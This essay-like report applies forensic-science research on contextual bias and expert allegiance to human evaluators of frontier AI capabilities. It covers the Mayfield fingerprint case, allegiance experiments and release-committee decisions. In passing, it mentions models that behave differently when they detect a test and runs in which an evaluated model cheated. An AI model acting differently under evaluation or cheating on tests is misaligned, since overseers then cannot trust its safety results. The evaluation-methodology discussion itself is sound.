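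Commercial stakes are not evidence of safety, but they can also be counted twice, once by the evaluators and once by the committee. Suppose the committee normally accepts up to a 5% chance that a cleared model is dangerous, but would accept up to 8% for a very valuable launch. It believes its evaluators use a criterion of 1, so it thinks a cleared model has a 4.5% chance of being dangerous and approves the release. But the evaluators also knew about the launch and had drifted to a criterion of 2, so the real chance is 11.3%, which is above even the committee's limit for a very valuable launch.

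Thompson proposes dividing the work as hospitals do. The doctor who makes a diagnosis needs the patient's whole history, but the specialist who reads a heart scan may do better without it. A release committee is like the doctor because it has to weigh capability against safeguards and the downsides of delay, while the evaluators are like the specialist. The analogy fits less well when the committee also makes the final capability judgment, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does, because the same people then need to know the release plan when deciding on release but not when judging capability.

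In a *Reply* to Thompson, Curley and colleagues agree that the paradox is an important argument and say they don't recommend routine use of irrelevant context. But they suggest that the paradox may be purely theoretical if the examiner and the jury both reach the right answer. They add that context can serve as a sanity check, since a result that clashes with all the other evidence may reveal a sample mix-up. They would also consider telling jurors which pieces of evidence are linked.

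An evaluator could do the sanity check after recording a first judgment, which would keep most of the benefit. Disclosing the links is harder, because people often don't know what influenced them. Thompson describes a consumer study in which shoppers compared four pairs of socks and strongly preferred whichever pair lay furthest to the right. They denied that position had mattered and credited the socks' quality. Similarly, an evaluator who truthfully reports having heard about a launch probably can't say how much it changed the verdict.

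Curley and colleagues are right that the harm to final decisions is mostly theoretical. A simulation supports the claim, but Sikorski and Gebharter acknowledge that nobody has tested it empirically on criminal verdicts, and they doubt anyone could. The arithmetic of double counting is sound, but how much double counting distorts real decisions depends on how strongly the context sways the experts.

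### What a clean test result can prove

Even an unbiased evaluator can draw only limited conclusions from a test in which nothing dangerous happens. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, one can be 95% confident that it answers fewer than 0.57% of such prompts harmfully, or about one in 174. That bound is useful for one kind of prompt, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the capability.

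A clean result is even less informative about rare behaviour. A model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully is 0.77 times as likely to produce a clean run of 520 prompts as a model that answers harmfully half as often. A ratio of 1 would mean that a clean run gave no evidence about which of the two models was being tested.

Skilled testers can learn much more from far fewer trials. If a team's full attempt succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and appears to succeed against 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt is nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial, even if it involves a hundred prompts, because the tester builds each prompt on the last. To check the 90% figure, evaluators need a positive control, which means trying the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur says that AI companies routinely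 build such models but almost never report the success rate. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even that rate will be too high.

How much evidence to demand depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In Kaur's formula, a clean result should multiply the odds of safety by at least L times the starting odds that the model is dangerous. (Kaur compares the harm of releasing a dangerous model with that of an unnecessary delay, which is close to the L used above.) With L at 100 and starting odds of 1 to 4, the factor is 25. A clearance in the invented example multiplies the odds by only 5.3 even before any drift, so a committee with those values should ask for more evidence before releasing the model.

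Knowing about the launch could also affect which answers a grader judges harmful. If a lenient grader overlooks half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on their rate for 520 clean prompts doubles to about 1.1%, although the published count is still zero.

### Verdicts and strength-of-evidence reports

Evaluators could avoid setting a criterion by reporting how strongly the results favour one hypothesis over the other. Some European forensic examiners already do this by reporting a likelihood ratio, or a phrase tied to one, such as "moderate support" for a ratio of 100. Most American examiners who compare patterns instead report a category such as "identification".

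Suppose a model scores 1.3 in the invented example. A dangerous model is 1.8 times as likely as a safe one to get that score. If one model in five is dangerous, there is a 31% chance that this one is. Evaluators with a criterion of 1 would flag it, while those with a criterion of 1.5 would clear it and tell the committee only that it was below the capability threshold. If the evaluators reported the ratio instead, the committee could see how close the call was, and the evaluators' criterion would no longer matter.

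The launch could still affect how evaluators read the evidence. If a hopeful evaluator scores the same transcripts 0.8 instead of 1.3, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.67 and the apparent chance of danger to 14%, even though no criterion is involved. Thompson thinks this could happen to forensic examiners too, and recommends that laboratories wishing to minimise contextual bias consider blinding, whichever reporting format they use. He also acknowledges that likelihood ratios are harder to understand than verdicts and that nobody has properly validated examiners' subjective estimates of them. He thinks verdicts haven't been properly validated either, but that their uncertainty is less visible.

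*Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* favours replacing subjective judgment with measurements and statistical models, which others can inspect and reproduce. AI evaluators can do this more easily than fingerprint examiners, because a computer can score many of their tests. This approach would help less when experts probe a model's biological abilities, because people still have to judge how useful an answer is.

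A company's rules require action once a model crosses a capability threshold, so someone also has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to conclude that it has. The release committee could make that decision using a criterion it wrote down before testing began, and would then have to defend any change to the criterion openly. The evaluators would still need shielding so that release dates and commercial stakes don't influence how they read the transcripts.

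## Experiments on what case information does to forensic examiners

On 11 March 2004, bombers attacked commuter trains in Madrid, and Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag linked to the attack. Eight days later the FBI identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. It arrested him on 6 May and held him for two weeks, according to *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Inspector General. Spanish police then matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

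Researchers often cite the case as an example of contextual bias, but the Inspector General's findings fit that description only in part.

### How the FBI's examiners came to agree

The first examiner found Mayfield by searching a database of prints from more than 47 million people. Such a search returns the prints most similar to the one from the scene, so it is also likely to return close matches from people who didn't leave it. As many as ten features of the print agreed in position with both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* treats this unusual similarity as a major cause of the error.

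The clearest evidence of bias comes from the examiner's own markings. Before he saw Mayfield's print, he marked seven features for the database search. After he saw it, he changed the type or position of five of them to fit Mayfield's print better, though four of those five had originally been correct. He eventually charted 15 points of agreement, five of which match nothing on Daoud's finger. In Dror's scheme this is bias from reference materials, which can occur without any background information about the suspect.

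A second examiner, an FBI retiree working for the bureau on contract, then verified the match, and the unit chief reviewed it. Both knew the first examiner's conclusion. An international panel of fingerprint experts thought this knowledge had "tainted" their work. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, however, didn't find enough evidence that it had biased the second examiner. He declined an interview and had left no notes, but witnesses described a careful examination.

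The unit chief admitted that his high regard for the other two had biased his own, more informal review. He also said that he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking over the unit in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The first examiners may have been very careful because they knew someone would check their work, or the checks may have caught very little.

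The Office gave some weight to a fourth, court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, who also matched the print to Mayfield. Moses had no FBI colleagues to offend, so his agreement counts against workplace pressure as the explanation. But he knew the FBI's conclusion, and later described when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His verdict is only weak evidence against contextual bias, which can arise whenever an expert knows the expected answer.

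The laboratory didn't know Mayfield was a Muslim when it first identified him. By 13 April, when Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative, the examiners had learned his religion and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. The unit chief conceded that the laboratory might have revisited the identification more sceptically if Mayfield had not had that background. The Office concluded that these facts probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its examiners. Irrelevant information therefore seems to have done most of its harm after the identification, when the FBI had a good reason to reconsider it.

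### Fingerprints

Researchers can vary what examiners know while keeping the evidence the same, which nobody can now do for the Mayfield case. When Dror proposed such an experiment in 2004, David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain that examiners wouldn't change their decisions, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*. Charlton urged Dror not to waste his time, but they went ahead with the experiment.

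Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year but didn't know when. A colleague handed each of them a pair of fingerprints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. In fact, the same examiner had declared the pair a match in a real case in 2000. The examiners had unlimited time and instructions to ignore the story and judge only the prints.

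One examiner again reported a match. Three now said the prints definitely didn't match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experts, who had heard no story, confirmed that all five pairs matched. The story had made examiners more likely to miss a real match, which is the same kind of error as clearing a model that has a dangerous capability.

The experiment tested only five examiners and had no comparison group that looked at old prints again without a story. Examiners sometimes contradict themselves even without one. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite a study in which examiners who received the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance of four or more changes among five examiners would be about 1 in 2,200. If these prints were unusually hard and the rate was 30%, the chance would be about 3%. So the story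 very probably had an effect, but we can't tell from this experiment how common such an effect is.

Dror and colleagues argue that the result would be striking even if another 45 examiners had all kept their original conclusions, because roughly 10% would still have been susceptible. This isn't convincing, since examiners change their conclusions about 10% of the time even without case information.

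The story was also extreme, since telling an examiner that a pair of prints is the FBI's most famous mistake practically gives away the answer. Dror and Charlton used more ordinary information in a second experiment in 2006. Six examiners each judged eight pairs of prints that they had judged before, and for some pairs they heard that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing such a story. This figure is probably a better guide to ordinary casework than four out of five, but it amounts to a handful of judgments and isn't far above the rate of ordinary inconsistency.

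An examiner whose judgments of the same material vary in no particular direction is unreliable but not biased. Dror and Rosenthal (2008), in *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, therefore measured both reliability and biasability, using experiments in which experts unknowingly judged the same material twice. Any test of AI evaluators would also need to measure both, or it would count ordinary noise as the effect of a launch date.

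### DNA, hard drives and gunshot wounds

A sample that mixes several people's DNA can require a lot of interpretation, despite DNA evidence's reputation for objectivity. *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used such a mixture from a real gang rape case in the US state of Georgia. One attacker had named other men in exchange for a lighter sentence, and state law required evidence to corroborate his testimony. The original analysts provided that corroboration by concluding that one of the men he named "cannot be excluded" as a contributor to the mixture.

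Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the case information, to 17 analysts at another laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to hear about the plea bargain. They compared 17 new opinions with one old conclusion from a case they had chosen. The original analysts may have differed from the 17 in training or laboratory rules, and about one analyst in 17 would have reached their conclusion even without hearing about the plea bargain. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework. The experiment is better evidence of noise, because the 17 analysts worked in the same laboratory under the same guidelines, had the same data, and still gave three different answers.

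Digital forensics, the examination of computers and phones for evidence, is closer to AI evaluation because the examiner has to decide where to look. Nina Sunde and Dror gave 53 digital examiners the same evidence file with different background stories. Those whose story suggested innocence reported the fewest traces of wrongdoing. Examiners given the same story also disagreed considerably about what they found and what it meant. If an AI evaluator stopped testing early because of their expectations, graders reading the transcripts afterwards could not correct for the missing tests.

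*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these experiments on professionals. The researchers recruited 252 people, many of them medical examiners or forensic pathologists. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs for four deaths, each from a single gunshot, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to read background stories that suggested either suicide or homicide. Across the four cases, people who read the suicide stories gave 153 final verdicts of suicide and 25 of homicide. Those who read the homicide stories gave 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide.

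Some participants gave a verdict on the photographs before they read the story, so the researchers could compare their verdicts before and after. In the first case, 22 of them initially said homicide and two said suicide. After they read the suicide story, three said homicide and 28 said suicide.

The effect is very large, but much of it isn't contextual bias as this report defines it. In one homicide story, police officers fired at a woman as she began to raise a gun. In the matching suicide story, officers lost sight of her and then heard a single shot. Someone deciding how she died should take those facts into account. Nearly half of the final answers that the experts could have given were also missing. The experiment shows that experts give a story great weight, and that recording an early judgment makes it possible to see this. It is much weaker evidence that they give weight to facts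 they ought to ignore.

### Facial recognition searches

When a camera records an unknown offender, police can use software to search a large collection of photographs for possible matches. A person then decides whether any of them shows the offender. Stewart and Kukucka simulated this with 149 members of the public. Each participant compared an offender's face with three candidates, all presumably innocent, and could answer that none matched.

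In one task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a different background. One had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison when this crime took place, and one had served in the military. Of the 84 participants who chose a candidate, 51% chose the man with the criminal record, 26% the man who had been in prison, and 23% the man who had served in the military. Being in prison at the time should have ruled a candidate out, so some participants probably noticed the word "prison" and missed its significance.

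In the other task, each candidate came with a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, supposedly from the software. Participants thought the man with the highest score looked most like the offender, rating him 4.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.2 for the man with the lowest. But they were no more likely to pick him as the offender.

The results are therefore mixed, and the participants were not very attentive, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had just read. All the faces in the biography task were Black and all those in the score task were white, so any difference between the tasks could come from the faces rather than from biographies influencing choices more than scores do.

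Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) found signs of a similar effect in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*. They showed 195 people short videos and then asked whether a face matched the person in each one. Some videos came with a statement about whether the face matched, supposedly from someone with exceptional skill at recognising faces. When the face did match and the statement said so, participants were faster, more confident and more accurate. People who were good at recognising faces were influenced too, though only one participant was good enough to count as exceptional.

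### What the systematic review counted

The standard summary of this research is Cooper and Meterko's *Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (2019), a systematic review of 29 studies in 14 disciplines. Eleven of the studies concerned fingerprints, and each of the other 13 disciplines had between one and three. Other researchers often cite the review as showing that all 29 studies demonstrate bias, but some found no effect, and two had flaws serious enough to make them nearly useless as evidence.

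In eleven studies, practitioners or trainees received information about the suspect or the crime, and nine of those studies found that it influenced their conclusions. In four studies, practitioners or trainees learned of an earlier examiner's decision, and all four found an effect. The results are fairly consistent, but a count of studies doesn't measure the size of the effect, and researchers may not have published some null results.

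According to Curley and colleagues, Cooper and Meterko also criticised the studies they reviewed because many samples were too small, some researchers used statistical tests whose assumptions didn't hold, and none described how they had randomised participants. Participants also differed in how much they knew about the purpose of the research, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

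### Studies that found little or nothing

Curley and colleagues describe several results that count against a strong effect. Kerstholt and colleagues found that irrelevant information made no difference when firearms examiners judged whether a particular gun had fired a bullet. In their second study, of real casework, the second examiner leaned more towards a match than the first, although they had expected the opposite because the first usually knew more about the case. An experiment on shoeprints also found no effect.

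Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim compared fingerprint experts with novices and found that context influenced the novices more. The novices made 46 errors and the experts made four. This is reassuring about experts, but context can influence an expert without causing an outright error, for example by leading them to report "inconclusive" instead of a definite conclusion.

Searston, Tangen and Eva found that participants declared more matches when the crime was severe, but their overall accuracy didn't change. Accuracy can stay the same even when people require less evidence to declare a match, if the extra correct matches offset the extra false ones. So this result isn't reassuring where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

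The null results suggest that context has little influence when the evidence is clear. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which context had more effect on difficult fingerprints than on easy ones, on distorted bite marks than on pristine ones, and on inconclusive lie detector charts than on conclusive ones. The average effect across easy and hard cases could therefore be close to zero even if context had a large effect on the hard ones.

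Experiments may also understate or overstate bias in real casework. Examiners who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual, which would hide bias. The crime laboratory in Houston disguises its test cases as real ones for this reason (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023, *Science, evidence, law, and justice*). An invented story may also influence examiners less than a confession in a live case. But participants who guess the purpose of an experiment may play along, which would exaggerate bias. The covert test of five fingerprint examiners avoided most of these problems, so it remains important despite its small size.

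The evidence makes it very likely that irrelevant information sometimes changes experts' judgments, mainly in close cases. It doesn't support any particular figure for how often this happens.

### Whether honest experts can discount what they know

Many experts accept all this but still think they don't need shielding themselves. They reason that they are honest and trained, and that they know which facts to ignore.

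The five examiners in the covert test had explicit instructions to ignore the story, and four of them changed their decision anyway, so the instructions clearly weren't enough. Instructions may still help a little, since one examiner didn't change the decision and nobody tested a group without them.

Experts are also poor judges of whether they need help avoiding bias. In a survey by Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues, summarised by Curley and colleagues, forensic examiners were most likely to see bias in other forensic disciplines, less likely to see it in their own discipline, and least likely to see it in their own judgments. They can't all be less biased than their colleagues. The FBI's unit chief recognised his own bias only after he knew that the match was wrong, too late to help Mayfield.

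We would expect this if the influence occurs before conscious reasoning begins. The examiner who changed five features of the Madrid print probably looked again at a blurred ridge and saw something different, without consciously adjusting the evidence to fit Mayfield. To correct for an influence, an expert has to know its size and direction, and an expert who overcorrects is biased the other way.

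It is less clear whether experience protects people. Langenburg's experts resisted context better than novices did. But Stewart and Kukucka cite a mock crime scene experiment in which misleading information influenced experienced investigators and students equally. They add that experience improves accuracy only when people learn whether their decisions were right. Evaluators of AI models seldom learn whether theirs were.

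### What carries over to capability evaluations

None of these experiments tested a release date or a revenue forecast, which, unlike most confessions, don't predict the right answer. The closest parallel is the severity of the crime, which also doesn't predict whether fingerprints match. Searston's participants still declared more matches in severe cases, and Albright and colleagues cite evidence that photographs of mutilated victims can make fingerprint examiners more willing to declare a match. So knowing the stakes can probably shift a person's decision criterion even when the stakes don't predict the right answer.

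AI evaluators, however, face opposing pressures. The thought of a biological attack should make them more likely to call a model dangerous, while the thought of a delayed launch should make them less likely to. Forensic experiments can't show which effect is stronger. Research on experts hired by one side of a dispute is more relevant to the commercial pressure.

The finding about ambiguity applies best to AI evaluation. Grading a multiple-choice virology test involves almost no discretion, but judging whether a long conversation would have helped a novice grow a virus is more like interpreting a DNA mixture. If context influences AI evaluators, it should therefore matter most for models close to a capability threshold.

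The effect is harder to study in capability evaluations because there is no known right answer. Two experts could confirm that the fingerprints in the covert test matched, but nobody can look up whether a model was truly above a capability threshold. If researchers told only some evaluators about a launch, they could still show that knowing about it changed verdicts, though not always which verdicts were wrong.

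Teamwork could reduce bias or spread it. In face-matching experiments by Dowsett and Burton, which Curley and colleagues discuss, pairs of people did better than individuals. In the Mayfield case, each additional expert made a wrong answer look more certain. AI evaluators who discuss a model every day and all know when it is due for release may be much less independent than the size of their team suggests. The four studies of earlier decisions in Cooper and Meterko's review add to this concern because they are the most consistent group in the review.

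Automated scoring removes some human discretion, but people still have to interpret the scores, and a score can itself bias them. Dror and colleagues showed this in 2012 with the ranked lists that fingerprint databases produce, which they shuffled before examiners saw them. As Stewart and Kukucka describe, examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. An AI evaluator who sees a low benchmark score before reading the transcripts might likewise read them less carefully.

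## Do experts favour the side that pays them?

About twenty American states let courts confine sexual offenders after their prison sentences end if they seem likely to reoffend. The prosecution and the defence can each bring in a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess the risk, often with the same standard tests. If there is an allegiance effect, the prosecution's experts should give the same offender higher risk scores than the defence's experts. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 108 practising experts who didn't know they were in an experiment.

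### How the deception worked

The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in two risk tests. In return, the experts agreed to come back and score case files for an out-of-state "justice system", which would pay them $100 a file. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states took the training, and 108 returned three weeks later.

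Each expert then met a retired lawyer for 15 minutes. He told half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes his remarks as slightly biased but realistic. He might tell the defence group, for example, that not every sex offender poses a high risk. He also hinted at more paid work in future. The experts then scored the same real case files, and only four guessed that the exercise was a set-up.

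One of the tests was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which runs from 0 to 40. On all three main files, the prosecution group scored the offender about three points higher on average than the defence group did. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in less than 3% of pairs.

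The biggest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations, measured against the spread among experts who scored the same file. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. That is a large effect for a 15-minute meeting, but many experts barely moved, and Murrie stresses that not everyone showed bias.

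The 0.85 doesn't apply directly to the earlier invented example of AI evaluators, because that example measured shifts against the spread among models, not among evaluators. The spread among offenders is a better comparison. Texas offenders whom the state screened for confinement had a standard deviation of about eight points on the PCL-R, so a three-point gap is a little over a third of a standard deviation. The invented example assumed a shift of half a standard deviation, which now looks plausible, if perhaps high. But the three-point gap is between two opposed groups, and without a neutral group the experiment can't show how far either side moved from an unbiased score.

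### Why random assignment matters

In real trials, lawyers choose their experts. A defence lawyer who knows that one psychologist always gives low scores will hire that psychologist, so the two sides' scores will differ even if being hired by one side doesn't change any expert's judgment. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a selection effect.

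Let s(P) be the score an expert would give an offender when working for the prosecution, and s(D) the score the same expert would give when working for the defence. Write E[ · | P] for the average over experts whom the prosecution hired, and E[ · | D] for the average over those whom the defence hired. The gap that a court sees has two parts:

E[s(P) | P] − E[s(D) | D] = E[s(P) − s(D) | P] + (E[s(D) | P] − E[s(D) | D]).

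The first term on the right is allegiance, the change in an expert's score caused by working for the prosecution instead of the defence. The term in brackets is selection, the difference that would remain between the two groups if all the experts worked for the defence. When researchers assign experts at random, the groups are alike on average, so the selection term is zero apart from chance and any consistent gap must be allegiance.

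The experiment doesn't show that money caused the gap, because both groups earned the same fee. The groups differed in which team the experts thought they had joined, the lawyer's slanted remarks, and whom they might hope to please for future work. The experiment can't separate these influences or rule out that a few experts skewed their scores on purpose. In a follow-up survey, most participants knew about allegiance in general but thought other people were the vulnerable ones. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

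Later experiments have given mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes two research teams that used the same letters from a supposed defence lawyer or prosecutor. Only one team found an allegiance effect.

Otzipka and Volbert ran an online experiment with 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany, who judged whether a child's allegation of abuse was credible. They told each participant, at random, that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had retained them. The credibility ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. However, participants working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the child's account than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Half the participants also used a structured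 method that had them check each piece of evidence against several competing explanations, but it had no significant effect on either measure.

The participants in the German experiment received only a small voucher and never met a lawyer, so they probably felt less pull towards their assigned side than the participants in the American one did. The allegiance effect seems to be real, but researchers can't produce it reliably, and its size in the 2013 experiment may not carry over to other settings.

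### Opposing experts in real trials

Murrie and Boccaccini's team had already seen the same pattern in court. They looked at 23 Texas trials in which an expert for each side had scored the same offender on the PCL-R. Agreement between the two sides was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*. The figure in the test's manual is 0.89. The state's expert scored the offender nearly eight points higher on average, and more than six points higher in 14 of the 23 cases.

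In another 19 trials the defence's expert gave no PCL-R score, perhaps because it would have hurt the defence or because the expert agreed with the state's expert. Even if all 19 had given the same score as the state's expert, the average gap across the trials would still exceed four points. But lawyers had chosen the defence's experts, so these figures combine the effects of allegiance and selection.

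The 0.39 can also mislead, because much of the disagreement behind it had nothing to do with sides. Boccaccini, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Do PCL-R Scores from State or Defense Experts Best Predict Future Misconduct*, found agreement of only 0.40 when two experts for the state scored the same offender, so experts on the same side can disagree as much as opponents do. The evidence for an allegiance effect is that opposing experts' scores differ consistently in one direction.

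To test which side was more accurate, Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, had two independent raters rescore 44 offenders from their files. The raters agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.95), but much less with the state's experts (0.29) or the defence's (0.14). They also gave higher scores than either side, so the state's scores, which were higher than the defence's, were closer to theirs on average.

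This doesn't prove that the state was right. The raters worked only from files, while the experts had usually also interviewed the offender, and two people who read the same documents can easily make the same mistakes. The raters agreed much more closely with the state's experts, at 0.63, on 44 other offenders whom the defence hadn't scored. Rufino and colleagues suggest that the disputed cases may have been harder to score.

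Boccaccini and colleagues tested which side's scores better predicted misconduct among 38 offenders after the courts had confined them. The two sides did about equally well. Given one offender who later misbehaved and one who didn't, either side's scores would have rated the first as higher risk about 70% of the time. With so few offenders, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But the result is consistent with experts who can still tell high risk from low risk but shift all their scores up or down.

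A shift like that matters a great deal when a rule depends on a fixed cutoff. Many experts treat a PCL-R score of 30 as the threshold for psychopathy. In eight of the 23 Texas trials, the state's expert put the offender at 30 or above and the defence's expert put him below, and the reverse never happened. Capability thresholds have the same weakness, because evaluators could rank a company's models perfectly from least to most dangerous and still clear one they should have flagged.

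### Counting facts and making judgments

The second test in the 2013 experiment was the Static-99R, which mostly counts recorded facts, such as an offender's age and past convictions. The allegiance effect was weaker on this test, but Pacific Standard reports that in 18 to 20% of pairs, the prosecution's expert still gave a score more than two standard errors higher.

Real cases show the same pattern. *Rater (dis)agreement on risk assessment measures in sexually violent predator proceedings* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2009) found that agreement between opposing experts was 0.64 on the Static-99, an earlier version of the test, and 0.42 on the PCL-R. The Static-99 scores also seemed less affected by which side had hired the expert.

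Giving AI evaluators a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, may not be enough to prevent this bias, because the experts in the experiment were already using one. The PCL-R has 20 items, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points, with a detailed manual, and the experts had just had two days of training in it. But some items, such as superficial charm and lack of remorse, depend on the scorer's judgment. Splitting one large judgment into 20 small ones still lets a scorer lean the same way on each. If an expert gives half a point more on average for six of the items, the total rises by three points, which is the whole gap between the two groups.

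In tests of an AI model, asking whether the attack code ran on the target machine is like scoring an item on the Static-99R, while asking whether an answer would have helped a novice past a difficult step is like scoring an item on the PCL-R, even if the result is recorded as a number. Evaluators could replace some questions about whether an answer would help a novice with more factual ones, such as whether it names the correct temperature.

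There should be a limit to how far scoring rules replace expert judgement. Palo Alto University describes a study in which experienced clinicians who had interviewed offenders gave more variable PCL-R scores than graduate students working from files, but the clinicians' scores predicted violence better. A virologist may similarly notice things that a checklist of facts would miss, such as an answer that contains every correct fact but would still fail in the lab, or an odd remark that solves the hardest problem.

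Experts can favour one side in how they report a score, even when the score itself is purely factual. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey by Chevalier and colleagues, in which 109 experts described how they report Static-99R results to courts. Those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to compare an offender with a high-risk group and to quote ten-year reoffending rates. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred to compare the offender with a routine group and quote five-year rates, and were more likely to mention the uncertainty. These choices can make the same score sound alarming or mild. The experts weren't randomly assigned to sides, so selection could explain some of the difference.

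AI evaluators make similar choices after scoring ends. They decide which baseline to compare the model with and how to treat runs in which it cheated, as METR had to with GPT-5.6 Sol. Fixing these choices before anyone sees the results would remove much of that freedom.

### The retaining side in an AI evaluation

Employees who evaluate their own company's models earn a salary from the company and often own shares in it. Shares tie their wealth to the company's launches in general, so hiding the date of one launch doesn't remove their financial interest. Outside contractors earn fees and hope for another contract. Organisations that test without a fee still need access to the next model. The lawyer in the 2013 experiment offered a similar reward by hinting at future work.

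Friendship may matter as much as any of these. Otzipka and Volbert list a sense of being on a team as one of three routes to allegiance, alongside financial dependence and a tendency to notice evidence that fits the employer's position. The experts in Murrie's study had known "their" lawyer for 15 minutes, whereas an evaluator at an AI company may have worked for years with the people who built the model. Finding the model dangerous could undo months of those colleagues' work.

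A lawyer in a confinement case wants the expert to reach one particular conclusion. An AI company wants to release its model, but it would also suffer badly if the model helped someone carry out an attack, and many of its staff took their jobs because they worry about that risk. This should weaken the pressure on evaluators to clear the model, perhaps by a lot.

However, a judge hears from experts on both sides and can at least see that their scores are eight points apart. A release committee usually has no opposing expert, so it would struggle to notice a bias that all its evaluators shared.

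Shielding can reduce only some of this bias. It can keep evaluators from hearing the closest counterparts to the lawyer's slanted remarks, such as the chief executive's hopes for a launch, but changing who pays and assigns evaluators is a separate remedy. Palo Alto University suggests that, where possible, psychologists first score a case without knowing who referred it. Transcript graders could similarly work without knowing which company's model wrote the transcripts, though evaluators who spend weeks probing a model could hardly avoid finding out.

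### Evaluators who expect danger

Some evaluators may lean towards finding danger. A charity whose donors fear AI catastrophe may find it easier to raise money after an alarming result, and its staff may feel disloyal if they report that a model is harmless. The 2013 experiment gives no reason to think that allegiance biases experts in only one direction. Experts whose employer wanted high-risk findings gave higher scores than those whose employer wanted low-risk ones.

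People can also become attached to a test. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) reviewed research on three tools for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, including the Static-99. The correlation between scores and reoffending was 0.37 in studies by the tools' authors and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The tools' authors may have used them more carefully. But a team that has spent a year building a test of biological danger may be too ready to believe that a high score means real danger.

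Experts' beliefs can influence which cases they take, and for which side. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists what they thought of the death penalty and which side they would work for in a case that might end in execution. The 18 who would work for the defence but not the prosecution were the group most opposed to the death penalty. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Another 42 would refuse such cases, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone.

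In AI, the people who worry most about catastrophe may similarly join outside evaluation groups or refuse to work with AI companies at all, which would leave the companies' own teams with people who worry less. But Neal measured experts' willingness to take cases, not whether their beliefs changed their findings. In the 2013 experiment, the side experts thought they were on explained differences in their scores, but their attitudes to sex offenders didn't. This is mildly reassuring about evaluators with strong views, as long as their organisation isn't also hoping for a particular answer.

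Shielding can treat both leanings alike only if the information manager applies the same test of relevance to everything. Knowing about a hurried launch might make a company employee more lenient and a worried outsider more severe, so withholding it could help with both. But a manager who hid the revenue forecast and passed on a colleague's remark that the model "feels terrifying" would bias evaluators towards false alarms. Neither the forecast nor the remark is relevant to what the transcripts show, and nor is news that campaigners want the company to pause or that a donor expects a critical report.

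A hidden lean towards reporting danger doesn't help a release committee, even though a false clearance could be far worse than a false alarm. The committee wouldn't know how much caution the reports already contained, so it might add too much of its own or start to ignore the evaluators' warnings.

A company also can't safely cancel out the two leanings by hiring one evaluator of each kind and averaging their verdicts. In the cases that Rufino and colleagues rescored, the independent raters' scores were on average higher than both sides' scores, so the midpoint between the state's and the defence's scores would have been further from the raters' scores than the state's score alone.

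## What is known about drift in frontier AI evaluations

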